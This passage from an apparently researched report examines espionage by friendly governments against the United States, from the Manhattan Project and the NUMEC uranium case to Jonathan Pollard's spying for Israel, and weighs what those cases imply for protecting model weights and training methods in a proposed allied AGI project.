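# Espionage by friendly governments against the United States, and what it implies for sharing AGI secrets with allies

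## What counts as spying by a friend, and which AI secrets are at stake

Governments collect intelligence on allies as well as enemies. The United States does it, and for decades friendly governments, meaning its treaty allies and close security partners, have done it to the United States. They have recruited American officials, infiltrated American companies and intercepted American communications. This matters in a new way because several writers have proposed that the United States and its allies together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. An allied project would give foreign officials and scientists access to work that Washington might otherwise keep to itself. If Britain, France, Israel and South Korea each sent fifty engineers, for example, one of those governments might use its people inside the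 project, or Americans sympathetic to it, to take whatever the agreement withheld from it.

Spying by a friendly government is easy to confuse with a citizen of an allied country spying for an adversary, or with a foreign company stealing secrets without any government behind it.

### Who is spying, and for whom

A friendly government spies for itself when its officers, or people working for them, obtain American secrets for that government's own use. It need not wish the United States any harm. *Economic Espionage* (Cooper 1996), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described the activities of five unnamed allies. Most of them wanted to help their own arms industries build and export advanced weapons without paying for the research.

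An ally's citizen who spies for an adversary is a different problem, because the ally's government is also a victim. Its fault is having vouched for the wrong person. The wartime atomic project lost secrets this way. Better vetting of individuals helps prevent such losses, but a promise by the ally not to spy does not.

Secrets can also reach an adversary through retransfer, in which an ally's government passes a secret it obtained from one country on to a third. Cooper reported that American intelligence officials had no indication that one of the five allies was targeting the United States, but worried that technology reaching that ally would probably end up in countries to which Washington would not sell. Another ally wanted American information partly to trade for political alliances and new sources of arms. A partner in an AGI project could therefore leak secrets without having stolen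 any.

In *Economic Espionage*, Freeh (1996), then FBI director, told senators that foreign students sometimes took jobs at American firms to steal from them. Often, he said, no intelligence service was involved, only a competing company or a government agency outside the intelligence world. Strictly defined, economic espionage is the theft of commercial or technical secrets to benefit a foreign government, so theft that benefits only a company does not qualify.

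It is hard to tell spying by a government from theft by a company. One of Cooper's five allies had no official foreign intelligence service. Its private companies collected intelligence, and its government obtained much of it. An earlier GAO statement, *Economic Espionage* (1992), acknowledged that investigators have difficulty determining whether a government sponsored a given theft. Scholars can confuse the two as well. Dictus (2022), in *Spying on Friends and Foes*, calls an American rocket scientist's sale of Air Force software to four Japanese companies one of the best examples of espionage by allied nations, although every buyer he names is a company.

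Much intelligence work is legal. Dictus points out that espionage is only one form of collection, alongside satellites and intercepted calls, and a diplomat who asks good questions at dinner breaks no law. Cooper described one ally's plan for "semi-overt" collection, which probably meant working harder to draw information out of government and business contacts. Such work becomes illegal when somebody hands over protected information.

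American law makes no exception for spying by friends. The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes anyone who passes on defence information intending, or having reason to believe, that it will injure the United States or give an advantage to any foreign nation. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), a Soviet agent and the naval investigator who had sold him reports argued that the material was innocuous. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that prosecutors need not prove injury. It reasoned that the word "advantage" would add nothing to the statute if it meant only advantage over the United States. It also noted that the Act does not distinguish between friend and enemy, and that a foreign government's status may change. The Act covers only information relating to the national defence, which the Court took to include military establishments and preparations for war. Secrets from a government-led AGI project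 would probably qualify, but it is less clear that a private company's training methods would.

### How a service recruits an insider

An insider is someone who has lawful access to secrets through their job and passes them on without permission. Freeh called insiders an intelligence collector's best source. Some insiders volunteer, and intelligence services find others through a routine. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal, discusses that routine, and MacDonald, a blogger, has condensed it into steps.

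An intelligence officer begins by spotting people who could supply what analysts or policymakers want. He assesses whether each one has the access and what might motivate that person to use it. The traditional CIA mnemonic for these motives is MICE, for money, ideology, compromise and ego. He then develops a relationship, partly to learn more and partly to see how the person responds to a first request, before recruiting them. After recruitment he acts as the insider's handler, setting tasks and receiving material, until he passes the insider to a colleague or ends the arrangement.

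According to *Clearance Holders*, an advice page on the website Military.com, all intelligence services start with a large number of contacts and narrow it to the one or two people who may be open to recruitment. A service that meets more Americans with access to secrets has better odds of finding a recruit, and friendly services meet a great many. Soviet diplomats in the Cold War could expect little cooperation from their American counterparts, but an allied service can draw on military attachés, exchange officers, joint research teams and companies with American subsidiaries, all of which have lawful reasons to deal with Americans. Dictus makes this argument about American collection in Western Europe, where Americans travelled and did business freely, but it also applies to allies in the United States. Freeh said that some allies use their considerable legitimate access there to collect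 sensitive information more easily than traditional adversaries can. He added that guards had caught foreign liaison officers, stationed at joint research projects to monitor progress, removing documents with restricted or classified markings.

A friendly service also asks an insider for a smaller betrayal than a hostile one does. Jonathan Pollard, the Navy analyst who spied for Israel, complained that American agencies were withholding information crucial to Israel's security. An insider who thinks this way can see his spying as making up for a failure to share. That excuse would come easily in a joint project, where the partner is already entitled to a good deal of information.

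An approach from a foreign intelligence service can look like ordinary professional contact. *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) summarises an early 2026 warning from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that oversees contractors' security. The agency warned that foreign services increasingly reach people in the defence industry through hiring, recruiting and professional outreach. The warning concerns foreign services in general, so it is weak evidence about allies.

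### Clearances and compartments

Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spying, relies partly on security clearances, which any AGI project would probably use too. A clearance is official permission, granted after a background check, to see secrets up to a stated level. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this check with those that most technology companies run, which typically cover criminal records and past employment. Government investigators also look at a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media. They take fingerprints and may require a polygraph test, and false answers can carry legal penalties. They use all this to judge whether the candidate is reliable and whether a foreign service could bribe, blackmail or persuade them.

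Compartmentation limits each person to the secrets their job requires, so even an engineer with a high clearance is not entitled to read everything at that level. Clearances make it less likely that an employee is a spy, and compartmentation limits what a spy can steal.

Neither protection is complete. Pollard and Robert Kim, the Navy computer specialist who gave documents to South Korea, both held clearances. A background check should turn up unexplained debts or regular meetings with a hostile embassy. Affection for an allied country is much harder to treat as a warning sign, because millions of loyal Americans have relatives, friends or business in such countries.

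Reporting rules have a similar problem. A government security notice reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists tells cleared contractors to report every contact with a known or suspected intelligence officer "from any country", which includes friendly ones. In an allied AGI project, however, American staff might meet with such officers every week. If they reported every meeting, the security office would soon struggle to pick out the reports that mattered.

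### What there is to steal

A friendly intelligence service would be interested in three kinds of secret held by an AGI project: its model weights, its algorithmic secrets, and its owner's plans and intentions.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are easy to copy, and whoever copies them can run the model and, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns, remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge or consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars, and lists possible thieves from amateur hackers to states. It also notes that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. Fears of weight theft therefore rest on the value of the weights and known weaknesses in their protection.

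Weights, at least, are files that have to leave a building on a device or over a network, so guards can watch for them. But a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explains that collecting data, training a model and refining it takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. Gekker and colleagues warn that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. They estimate that AI companies could defend themselves against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, but that protection against the best-funded state services would take at least five years and need government help. Several of these researchers work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in what they recommend. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more pessimistic and calls security against a superpower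 implausible. Most friendly services have smaller budgets than a superpower's, but in a joint project they would start with inside access.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training a model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes them as knowledge that could let a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources or give it new abilities. Companies publish less and less of this knowledge for commercial reasons, and according to the paper, protecting it is probably more neglected than protecting weights. People can carry these secrets in memory, so searching employees as they leave work would not find them. *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines a researcher at an American company who visits an adversary country, where officials demand research ideas before letting the researcher leave. An ally would hardly need threats, because its engineers would go home when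 their postings ended and take jobs in national laboratories, still knowing the secrets. Whether that counts as spying would depend on what they had promised and what their government asked them to do with the knowledge.

The owner's plans and intentions include how close the project is to AGI, when the United States means to use the system and for what, which partners it will leave out of which decisions, and what it would do if a rival came close to AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this information mainly as a target for rivals. In its account, a state that fears another's AI project will first spy on it, and may then decide to sabotage it. An ally would also have reason to spy if its security or economy came to depend on an American system, because it would want to know how Washington planned to use that system and might not believe what Washington told it.

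There is some evidence that governments seek this kind of information about their friends. Freeh listed unpublished American trade positions, technology transfer rules and draft legislation among the things foreign governments wanted. Dictus looked at the American side, sorting topics in the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary, from 1961 to 1973 by the country they concerned. Items on communist states leaned towards missiles, borders and troops, while those on NATO members dealt more with coalition politics, European institutions and the dollar. This evidence is indirect, since it shows what Americans told their president about allies half a century ago, but it fits the idea that governments worry less about a friend's weapons than about its decisions.

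An agreement to build AGI jointly would change what counts as spying and which secrets are at stake. If the partners received the weights, copying them would no longer be theft, and the main fear would be that a partner might pass them to others. If they received a finished system but none of the training methods, the methods would become the main target. The leading member's plans and intentions would remain secret and worth spying on under almost any arrangement, because no partnership is likely to share its leader's private deliberations.

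### How much each kind of evidence can prove

The evidence for claims that a friendly government has spied varies widely in quality. A conviction or guilty plea is the strongest kind, because a court has tested the facts or the defendant has admitted them. But it establishes what the insider did and may not show who in the foreign government ordered it. Dictus argues that when one friend catches another spying, both have an incentive to hide it, so the public record probably severely understates the number of such cases.

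Official reports come next, and their wording matters. Cooper states as fact that one ally's intelligence organisation paid an American government employee for classified documents. In the same list, he writes that agents "allegedly" stole design plans and that a company "is suspected of" monitoring a Pentagon telecommunications system. An accusation is not proven just because it appears in an official document. Officials can also have their own aims. Freeh, for example, was asking Congress for a new law against economic espionage when he described the threat.

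Press reports that rely on unnamed officials are weaker evidence than these. The reporter may know who the officials are, but readers cannot judge their access or motives. The accused government often denies the story, and its denial belongs beside the claim, although governments deny true allegations as well as false ones.

Rumour is the weakest evidence, even when it appears alongside better evidence. Cooper identified the five allies only by letter. An online copy of his testimony, GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996), opens with a note labelled "RUMINT", intelligence slang for rumour. The note assigns countries to four of the letters and puts question marks against the fifth.

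## Allied scientists and atomic secrets, 1943 to the 1970s

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the closest precedent for an allied AGI project because scientists from friendly countries worked inside it. Britain had already begun bomb research under the codename Tube Alloys, and in August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed an agreement in Quebec that joined the two efforts. According to History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, Britain then moved its development work to the United States and sent several scientists to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Other British scientists worked on nuclear reactors at an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, alongside French colleagues who had escaped the German occupation. The Quebec agreement barred each government from passing atomic information to third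 parties without the other's consent.

### Klaus Fuchs and the British mission

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who joined the Communist Party in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis took power. He later became a British citizen, and was cleared to work on Tube Alloys from 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history of the case. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had concerns about him. But *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how Rudolf Peierls, the refugee physicist who wanted him for the work, vouched for him. It adds that Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs during the war because winning took priority.

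Fuchs was already a Soviet source when Britain sent him to the United States in 1943. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his first offer of Tube Alloys research to late 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. American officials did not check his background themselves. The FBI's file on the case records that General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, relied on a British assurance that British security had cleared every member of the mission. The FBI had agreed in April 1943 to investigate the project's staff only when military intelligence asked. The project gave the bureau Fuchs's name in March 1944, after the bureau asked who the British were, but never requested a check on any of them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a 2025 article on what an AI version of the project would need, states that the FBI conducted rigorous background checks on everyone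 in the original, which is wrong for the British mission.

MI5 also did not share all its doubts about Fuchs. Its declassified files record a decision not to tell the Americans too much about his background. They show that one officer thought he would be less of a security risk in America, where he would find it hard to contact communists.

In New York, and later in Santa Fe, Fuchs met Harry Gold, an American courier for Soviet intelligence. According to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, the material he handed over included thirteen papers and a long report on separating uranium isotopes by diffusion, the approximate amount of plutonium a bomb required, the type of core, and the difficulty of detonating explosives at many points at once. He could load secret documents, among them a scale drawing of the plutonium bomb, into his car and drive out of Los Alamos. In an extract from his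 confession reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he called giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb's design "the worst I have done".

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design. Fuchs's information saved the Soviets time, though they would probably have built a bomb within a few years anyway. Theodore Hall, an American at Los Alamos, also gave Soviet intelligence the design. Keeping the British out would therefore not have kept the design secret, but it would have deprived Soviet scientists of the second source that helped convince them the design was genuine and not an American trick.

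American codebreakers exposed Fuchs. In an operation called Venona, they deciphered Soviet messages about a source codenamed Rest, and in August 1949 the FBI obtained a document that Rest had passed to Moscow in 1944. Fuchs had written it. The bureau then told British intelligence that his name also appeared in a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents, and in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a mathematician whom Canadian authorities had detained and released in an earlier spy case. MI5 had watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his handlers. It monitored his post and telephone in 1949 and again found nothing. Since prosecutors could not reveal Venona in court, they needed a confession, and an MI5 interrogator obtained one in January 1950. According to the National Archives catalogue, the conviction rested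 on that confession alone. On 1 March, after a 90-minute trial, the judge gave Fuchs the maximum sentence of fourteen years.

Poor vetting caused this loss. British officials had reasons to doubt Fuchs but set them aside, and American officials accepted their conclusion without seeing those reasons. Britain was the source of the leak, but the secrets went to the Soviet Union. Britain lost secrets of its own too, since Fuchs kept spying until early 1949 from Harwell, the British atomic research establishment. The Soviet Union had been a wartime ally, and Dick White, a later head of MI5, thought Fuchs acted out of anger at Britain and America for withholding vital information from it. But neither government had admitted the Soviet Union to the project, and by the time of Fuchs's trial both regarded it as an adversary.

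American investigators depended on the British even to learn what Fuchs had taken. An FBI agent reached London the day after Fuchs's arrest and left five weeks later without having spoken to him. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, complained of a lack of cooperation. Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, replied that British law ruled out an interview until the trial was over and the time for an appeal had passed, and that his officers had told the agent what the confession contained. FBI officers finally questioned Fuchs between 20 May and 2 June 1950, and he identified photographs of Gold. The FBI maintained that the delay had seriously impaired its search for his American contacts. If an allied engineer in an AGI project came under suspicion after flying home, American investigators would similarly depend on the ally's government for information and access to the suspect.

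### Alan Nunn May in Canada

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, gave the Soviet Union 162 micrograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a uranium bomb, and information on the Canadian reactor work. He had also visited the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. The case came to light in September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents. Nunn May confessed in February 1946 and received a ten-year prison sentence in May.

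Vetting failed here too. Nunn May was British by birth, so a check that concentrated on foreign origins would have missed him. The warning sign was his commitment to communism, which Kassimeris and Price show MI5 took seriously only after his exposure. MI5 then re-examined its records on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or who it believed had been on the far left. That review led to the fruitless surveillance of Fuchs.

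### What the French scientists took home

The French scientists in Montreal served a friendly government. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had worked in Paris before the war with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group was among the first to show that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. They escaped to Britain in 1940 with most of the world's supply of heavy water, which some reactors need. Halban became the first director of the Montreal laboratory, and Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt joined it. Goldschmidt, a chemist, had already spent part of 1942 in Chicago learning to handle plutonium.

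In July 1944 Auger, Guéron and Goldschmidt arranged, without permission, for Charles de Gaulle, the Free French leader, to hear about the atomic bomb during a visit to Ottawa. The conversation lasted a few minutes and conveyed the bomb's existence and importance, but little about its design. That November Halban travelled to Paris with British approval and described some of the Montreal work to Joliot-Curie. Groves was furious because he believed information had gone to a third country without American consent.

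After the war most of the group went home and joined the French atomic energy commission, which de Gaulle's government founded in October 1945. Kowarski, who had led the construction of Canada's first reactor, directed the building of France's first, which started up in December 1948. Goldschmidt's chemists separated France's first plutonium in 1949, drawing on the methods he had learned in Chicago and developed in Montreal.

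This knowledge gave France a head start on reactors and on making plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, but it did not include how to build one. None of these men had worked at Los Alamos, and France did not test a weapon until February 1960. Much of the delay was political. Joliot-Curie, the commission's first scientific head, was a communist who opposed making atomic weapons, and French governments did not firmly commit to a bomb until the later 1950s.

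France obtained atomic secrets because its scientists had access to them. Vetting would not have stopped the scientists, because they were loyal to France and their work in Montreal was lawful. Their conversation with de Gaulle was a breach, but France got most of the benefit later, when they used at home what they had learned abroad. Compartmentation limited the transfer, since the French worked on reactors and chemistry, not weapon design. Algorithmic secrets could be transferred in the same way.

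### The Atomic Energy Act and Britain's own bomb

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It transferred the Manhattan Project's work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created a legal category, restricted data, which covered the making of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel for power. The Act closed this information to every foreign country, including Britain. It barred exchanges even on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards against weapons were working. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec agreement, or that Roosevelt and Churchill had privately agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war. Fuchs's spying had not yet been discovered, but the Canadian spy case had broken in February 1946, while senators were considering the bill, and it strengthened those who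 wanted tight control.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted the British government's access to atomic secrets more effectively than it restricted Klaus Fuchs's. It required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people who would see restricted data. Yet when a British office in Washington asked the AEC on 22 October 1947 to clear Fuchs for a visit, the commission cleared him by letter sixteen days later, and the FBI found no record of a request to check his name. Fuchs attended a meeting about which wartime papers the partners could declassify. In February 1950, days after his arrest, the commission's general manager confirmed that its policy was still to accept British and Canadian clearances, as those countries accepted American ones. In March the FBI proposed that foreign services at least submit a report on anyone they cleared.

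Britain responded to its exclusion by building its own bomb. A small group of ministers secretly made the decision in January 1947, and William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. He and other returning members of the mission, including Fuchs, brought back a good deal of knowledge, but Britain still had to build its own reactors and plutonium plant. It tested its first weapon off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

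There is no publicly known case of Britain recruiting American insiders to get around the Act. This is evidence against the argument that exclusion drives allies to spy, but it is weak because British scientists already knew much of what Britain needed. Exclusion delayed Britain's program by several years and cost it a great deal of money, but did not stop it from becoming a nuclear power.

The two governments resumed limited exchanges in 1948 and were discussing a fuller partnership when Fuchs's arrest halted the talks. Senator John Bricker took the arrest as proof that he had been right to oppose using foreign scientists on atomic projects. To show Washington that it took security seriously, Clement Attlee's government introduced positive vetting, under which officials actively investigate a person's background before granting access. Some cooperation on atomic intelligence continued, and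 Goodman's *Spying on the Nuclear Bear* describes how the British and Americans found ways around the legal restrictions in that field.

Full cooperation resumed in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress amended the Act to let the president share weapon design information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified, having built its own weapons while American cooperation was restricted. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

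### The uranium missing from Apollo

In the 1960s, Israel was suspected of obtaining bomb material rather than knowledge. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania, from highly enriched uranium leased from the AEC. Such uranium contains enough uranium-235 to fuel a bomb. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, was a chemist who had helped develop the reactor of the first nuclear submarine. He strongly supported Israel, and NUMEC had a joint venture with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission.

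An AEC inventory in 1965 found a serious shortage. The figures vary because they cover different periods and treat known losses differently. Mattson, in *The NUMEC Affair*, an annotated collection of declassified documents, gives the following:

| Period | Uranium-235 unaccounted for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of operations to the 1965 inventory | 178 kg | AEC survey, which could not explain 93.8 kg of it |
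| To the end of 1966 | about 260 kg | GAO review, about 1.2% of the uranium-235 the plant had received |
| To 1968 | 269 kg | Later Energy Department report |
| 1957 to 1978 | 337 kg | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate, after subtracting uranium recovered from the plant or left in its walls and floors |

Gilinsky and Mattson write in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014) that more than 330 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium had disappeared by 1968. Mattson's documents suggest that this is roughly the total for the plant's whole life, and that part of it disappeared under a different owner.

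The early investigations were poorly designed to find a theft. AEC staff told the commissioners in February 1966 that their accounting system presumed honesty and might not reveal a deliberate diversion, but the commission decided that an FBI inquiry was not warranted. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June, they asked whether he should have registered as a foreign agent and did not ask about the uranium. In April 1968 Richard Helms, the CIA's director, requested an investigation of Shapiro's ties to Israel, and the FBI tapped Shapiro's telephone without a warrant. Hoover reported that Shapiro had strong Israeli sympathies and recommended ending his access to secrets. The AEC declined to act, and Hoover closed the inquiry in 1969. In 1976, eleven years after the inventory, Attorney General Edward Levi finally ordered the FBI to investigate the disappearance itself. By then the CIA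 had told the NRC that it believed the uranium was in Israel.

The case for a diversion is circumstantial but substantial. Gilinsky and Mattson note that NUMEC lost a larger share of its uranium than comparable firms did, kept poor records, and regularly sent nuclear shipments to Israel that the AEC did not check. In September 1968 four Israelis with intelligence connections visited the plant, among them Rafi Eitan, who later ran the spy Jonathan Pollard for LAKAM, Israel's scientific intelligence bureau. NUMEC said they had come to discuss plutonium-powered generators using unclassified information. The visit shows a relationship with Israeli intelligence, but it cannot show how the uranium left, because the shortage was already three years old. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that in spring 1965 he had seen containers of the type used for enriched uranium being loaded onto a truck,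 with shipping papers marked for Israel. He was speaking fifteen years after the event and had a grievance against the plant's new owner.

The most important evidence is a set of environmental samples that the CIA reportedly took near Dimona, the Israeli nuclear site. Officials who heard CIA briefings said the samples contained highly enriched uranium from the U.S. government's plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The United States had legally sold Israel enriched uranium for a research reactor, which could explain the samples. Mattson answers that this fuel was 93 percent enriched, while the material near Dimona was 97.7 percent, a grade that only Portsmouth made and that was used only in naval fuel, which NUMEC processed. His answer depends on the 97.7 figure, and the CIA has not published the measurement. The journalist Seymour Hersh also reported that Carl Duckett, the CIA official who had briefed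 the NRC, acknowledged that there was no meaningful correlation between the samples and NUMEC's uranium, though Mattson disputes this.

The loss may also have an innocent explanation. Charles Keller, who led the AEC's oversight of the plant's uranium accounts, thought that sloppy handling had probably lost most of the material, though he added that a thief would choose exactly such a plant. *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) raises the possibility that some of it lies in a nearby nuclear waste dump. Shapiro told the FBI in 1977 that to his knowledge there had been no diversion, and he emphatically denied any part in one. He repeated his account to Congressman Morris Udall the following year. Prosecutors never charged him, and he died in 2016.

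Officials who saw the secret evidence disagreed about it. IRmep's *US Weapons-Grade Uranium Diverted to Israel*, a press release from a group critical of pro-Israel advocacy, quotes a 1969 paper by Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, which referred to "circumstantial evidence" that Israel had illegally obtained American material. In 1977 a White House aide called the CIA's case "persuasive, though not conclusive", while his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told President Carter that the evidence pointed both ways. The GAO could not determine whether a diversion had occurred, according to its 1978 report, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, makes the strongest claim, writing in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* that Israeli theft is beyond reasonable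 doubt. No court has tested that claim, and the public evidence supports only a strong suspicion.

If Israel did get the uranium, it did so through a private company, and weak controls on the material made this easier. Its motive would have been that it had no legal supply of bomb fuel. Vetting mattered less, since officials knew about Shapiro's sympathies and contacts and let him keep his clearance. The case was hard to prove because the FBI began looking for a theft a decade late, prosecutors probably could not have used the wiretaps in court, and the CIA kept some of what it knew from the FBI to protect its sources. The White House also had diplomatic reasons for caution. In August 1977, with the secretary of state about to visit the Middle East, Brzezinski wrote to Carter that it was difficult to keep public attention away from the CIA's information. Decades later, when Mattson assembled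 his documents, the CIA was still withholding the records behind its conclusion.

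## Jonathan Pollard and Israel's scientific intelligence bureau, 1979 to 2021

No court ever tested the suspicion that Israel took uranium from Apollo, but Jonathan Pollard, who spied for Israel, pleaded guilty. Pollard was a civilian analyst in American naval intelligence who sold Israel suitcases full of secret documents in 1984 and 1985. He described the operation to investigators, who checked his answers with a polygraph. Israel later admitted that he had been its agent.

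Much of the public record comes from the CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), a damage assessment that the agency released only in fragments until a government appeals panel overruled it in 2012. The version now public includes most of the chapters on how Pollard worked but redacts most of those on the damage he did. Its account of his dealings with the Israelis relies largely on his own statements. The CIA thought he had probably exaggerated his importance, although his polygraph tests tended to support his good faith.

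### The understanding of 1951

In 1951 the United States and Israel reached a secret understanding that their intelligence services would cooperate and not spy on each other. By the usual account, David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, proposed the partnership on a visit to Washington. Reuven Shiloah, the first head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, then settled the terms with the CIA. Neither government has published a text, so it is unclear exactly what they promised or which agencies the promise covered.

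Neither side seems to have kept to it strictly. Israel imprisoned Yosef Amit, one of its own military intelligence officers, for spying for the United States. According to *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case* (Richelson, 2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, each government considered the other a legitimate intelligence target. American officials were alarmed that Israel had run a human agent inside their government, but Amit's conviction suggests that Washington was willing to do much the same.

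Pollard was run by LAKAM, a bureau of the Israeli defence ministry, rather than by Mossad. LAKAM is the Hebrew abbreviation for the Bureau of Scientific Relations. Israel set it up in the late 1950s to guard its nuclear programme and obtain what the programme needed from abroad. The bureau later collected other scientific and military technology, partly through science attachés at Israeli embassies and consulates. Rafi Eitan took charge of it in 1981. He was a former Mossad officer who had helped capture the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann and had visited the Apollo uranium plant in 1968.

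The CIA apparently knew little about LAKAM. In the 1970s it compiled a 47-page survey of the Israeli services, which Iranians seized from the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Richelson points out that the survey never mentions the bureau. Pollard first assumed he was working for Mossad. A promise from Mossad not to spy would have offered little protection if another agency, which the CIA was not watching, could do the spying instead.

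### How the Navy came to trust Pollard

Pollard grew up mostly in Indiana, in a family that supported Israel, and said he had dreamed of emigrating there since he was twelve. As a student at Stanford, he falsely told acquaintances that he worked for Mossad. In 1978 the CIA rejected his fellowship application because he admitted to extensive and recent marijuana use. The Navy hired him in September 1979. When it asked what the CIA had learned about him, the agency refused to say.

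On his job application, Pollard claimed a master's degree he had not completed. The Navy gave him an interim top secret clearance that November, before it finished checking his background. Early in 1980 he volunteered to collect intelligence from a South African military attaché for Task Force 168, a Navy unit that worked with human sources. He invented South African contacts and told a supervisor that his father, a microbiologist, had been the CIA's station chief in that country. He then attended meetings against orders and gave the attaché classified information. A psychologist who examined Pollard described him as grandiose and manipulative, and recommended therapy and non-sensitive work. The psychologist thought he might well reveal secrets carelessly but was unlikely to spy.

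The Navy suspended Pollard's top secret clearance in the summer of 1980, and he filed a grievance. A Navy-approved psychiatrist then judged that he was not a security risk but advised his superiors to supervise him closely. The Navy restored his access in January 1982, and his office sent quarterly reports on him until October. He earned outstanding ratings and a promotion in 1983, and his supervisors tolerated his tall stories.

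In June 1984 Pollard moved to the Anti-Terrorist Alert Center, a new office in the Naval Investigative Service. The personnel file that arrived with him omitted his time with Task Force 168 and his grievance. The investigative service had looked into his South African dealings in 1980, but it kept that case outside its open files, and no one familiar with the case knew that he had joined the staff. That summer the Navy's credit union reported that he was behind on a debt of about $4,000, but his office did not tell security officials.

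The doubts recorded about Pollard concerned his honesty, stability and finances. The Navy could have excluded him on those grounds without asking how he felt about Israel.

### From volunteer to paid agent

Pollard told investigators that two events had led him to spy. In 1982 he attended an exchange of scientific intelligence with Israel, and he claimed that the American delegation there withheld material it was permitted to share. In October 1983 a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and he concluded from Washington's weak response that Israel could not rely on the United States in a crisis. The following spring he and his girlfriend, Anne Henderson, asked a friend to act as an intermediary with the Israelis, but the friend refused.

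In late June 1984 a pro-Israel activist who knew Pollard's family offered to introduce him to Aviem Sella. Sella was an Israeli air force colonel who had commanded the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor and was studying computer science at New York University. Pollard immediately offered his services at their first meeting, in a Washington hotel bar, so Sella did not have to win him over gradually, as intelligence officers usually must.

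Sella doubted that American security could be as lax as Pollard described, and asked for a sample. At their second meeting Pollard opened a briefcase containing a three-volume study of Saudi Arabia's armed forces and satellite pictures of the bombed reactor. Sella told him the material was much better than what Israel had. To arrange further meetings, Sella assigned a Hebrew letter to each of several pay telephones near Pollard's home. He would call Pollard at home and mention a letter, and Pollard would go to the matching telephone and wait for another call.

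Eitan took over in November 1984, when Pollard spent three days with him in Paris. Joseph Yagur, the science counsellor at the Israeli consulate in New York, replaced Sella as Pollard's handler. The Israelis agreed to pay Pollard $1,500 a month, roughly his take-home pay from the Navy. They also gave him at least $10,000 in cash and bought a diamond and sapphire ring for Henderson, by then his fiancée. Pollard said the ring and the trip were gifts from a rich uncle, "Joe Fisher", whom he and the Israelis had invented. Sella had told Pollard to keep the spying secret from Henderson, but Pollard had told her at once.

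Eitan also tried to strengthen Pollard's loyalty. He gave Pollard an alarming briefing on how quickly Syria could overrun Israel, and held a ceremony that supposedly made him an Israeli citizen. He instructed Pollard to resign if the Navy ever required a polygraph test, and assured him that Israel could contain any action the Americans took.

### How the documents left the building

Pollard's new job was to analyse terrorism, drug trafficking and instability in North America and the eastern Caribbean. He held a courier card, which let him carry classified material out of Defense Department buildings without being questioned. On 22 January 1985 he spent four or five hours loading five suitcases of documents into his car. He told the security guard he was taking them to another building for a project, and the guard let him keep the door open so he could come and go.

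The next day he delivered the suitcases to an apartment on Van Ness Street in Washington, the home of Irit Erb, a secretary at the Israeli embassy. The Israelis copied the documents he had to return to government repositories, and he took the originals back, so their absence went unnoticed. From then on he made deliveries every other Friday and usually collected the originals that weekend. On the last Saturday of each month he met Yagur to discuss what Israel wanted next. The Israelis later obtained a second apartment in the building and put only copying equipment in it. They raised Pollard's pay to $2,500 a month in February.

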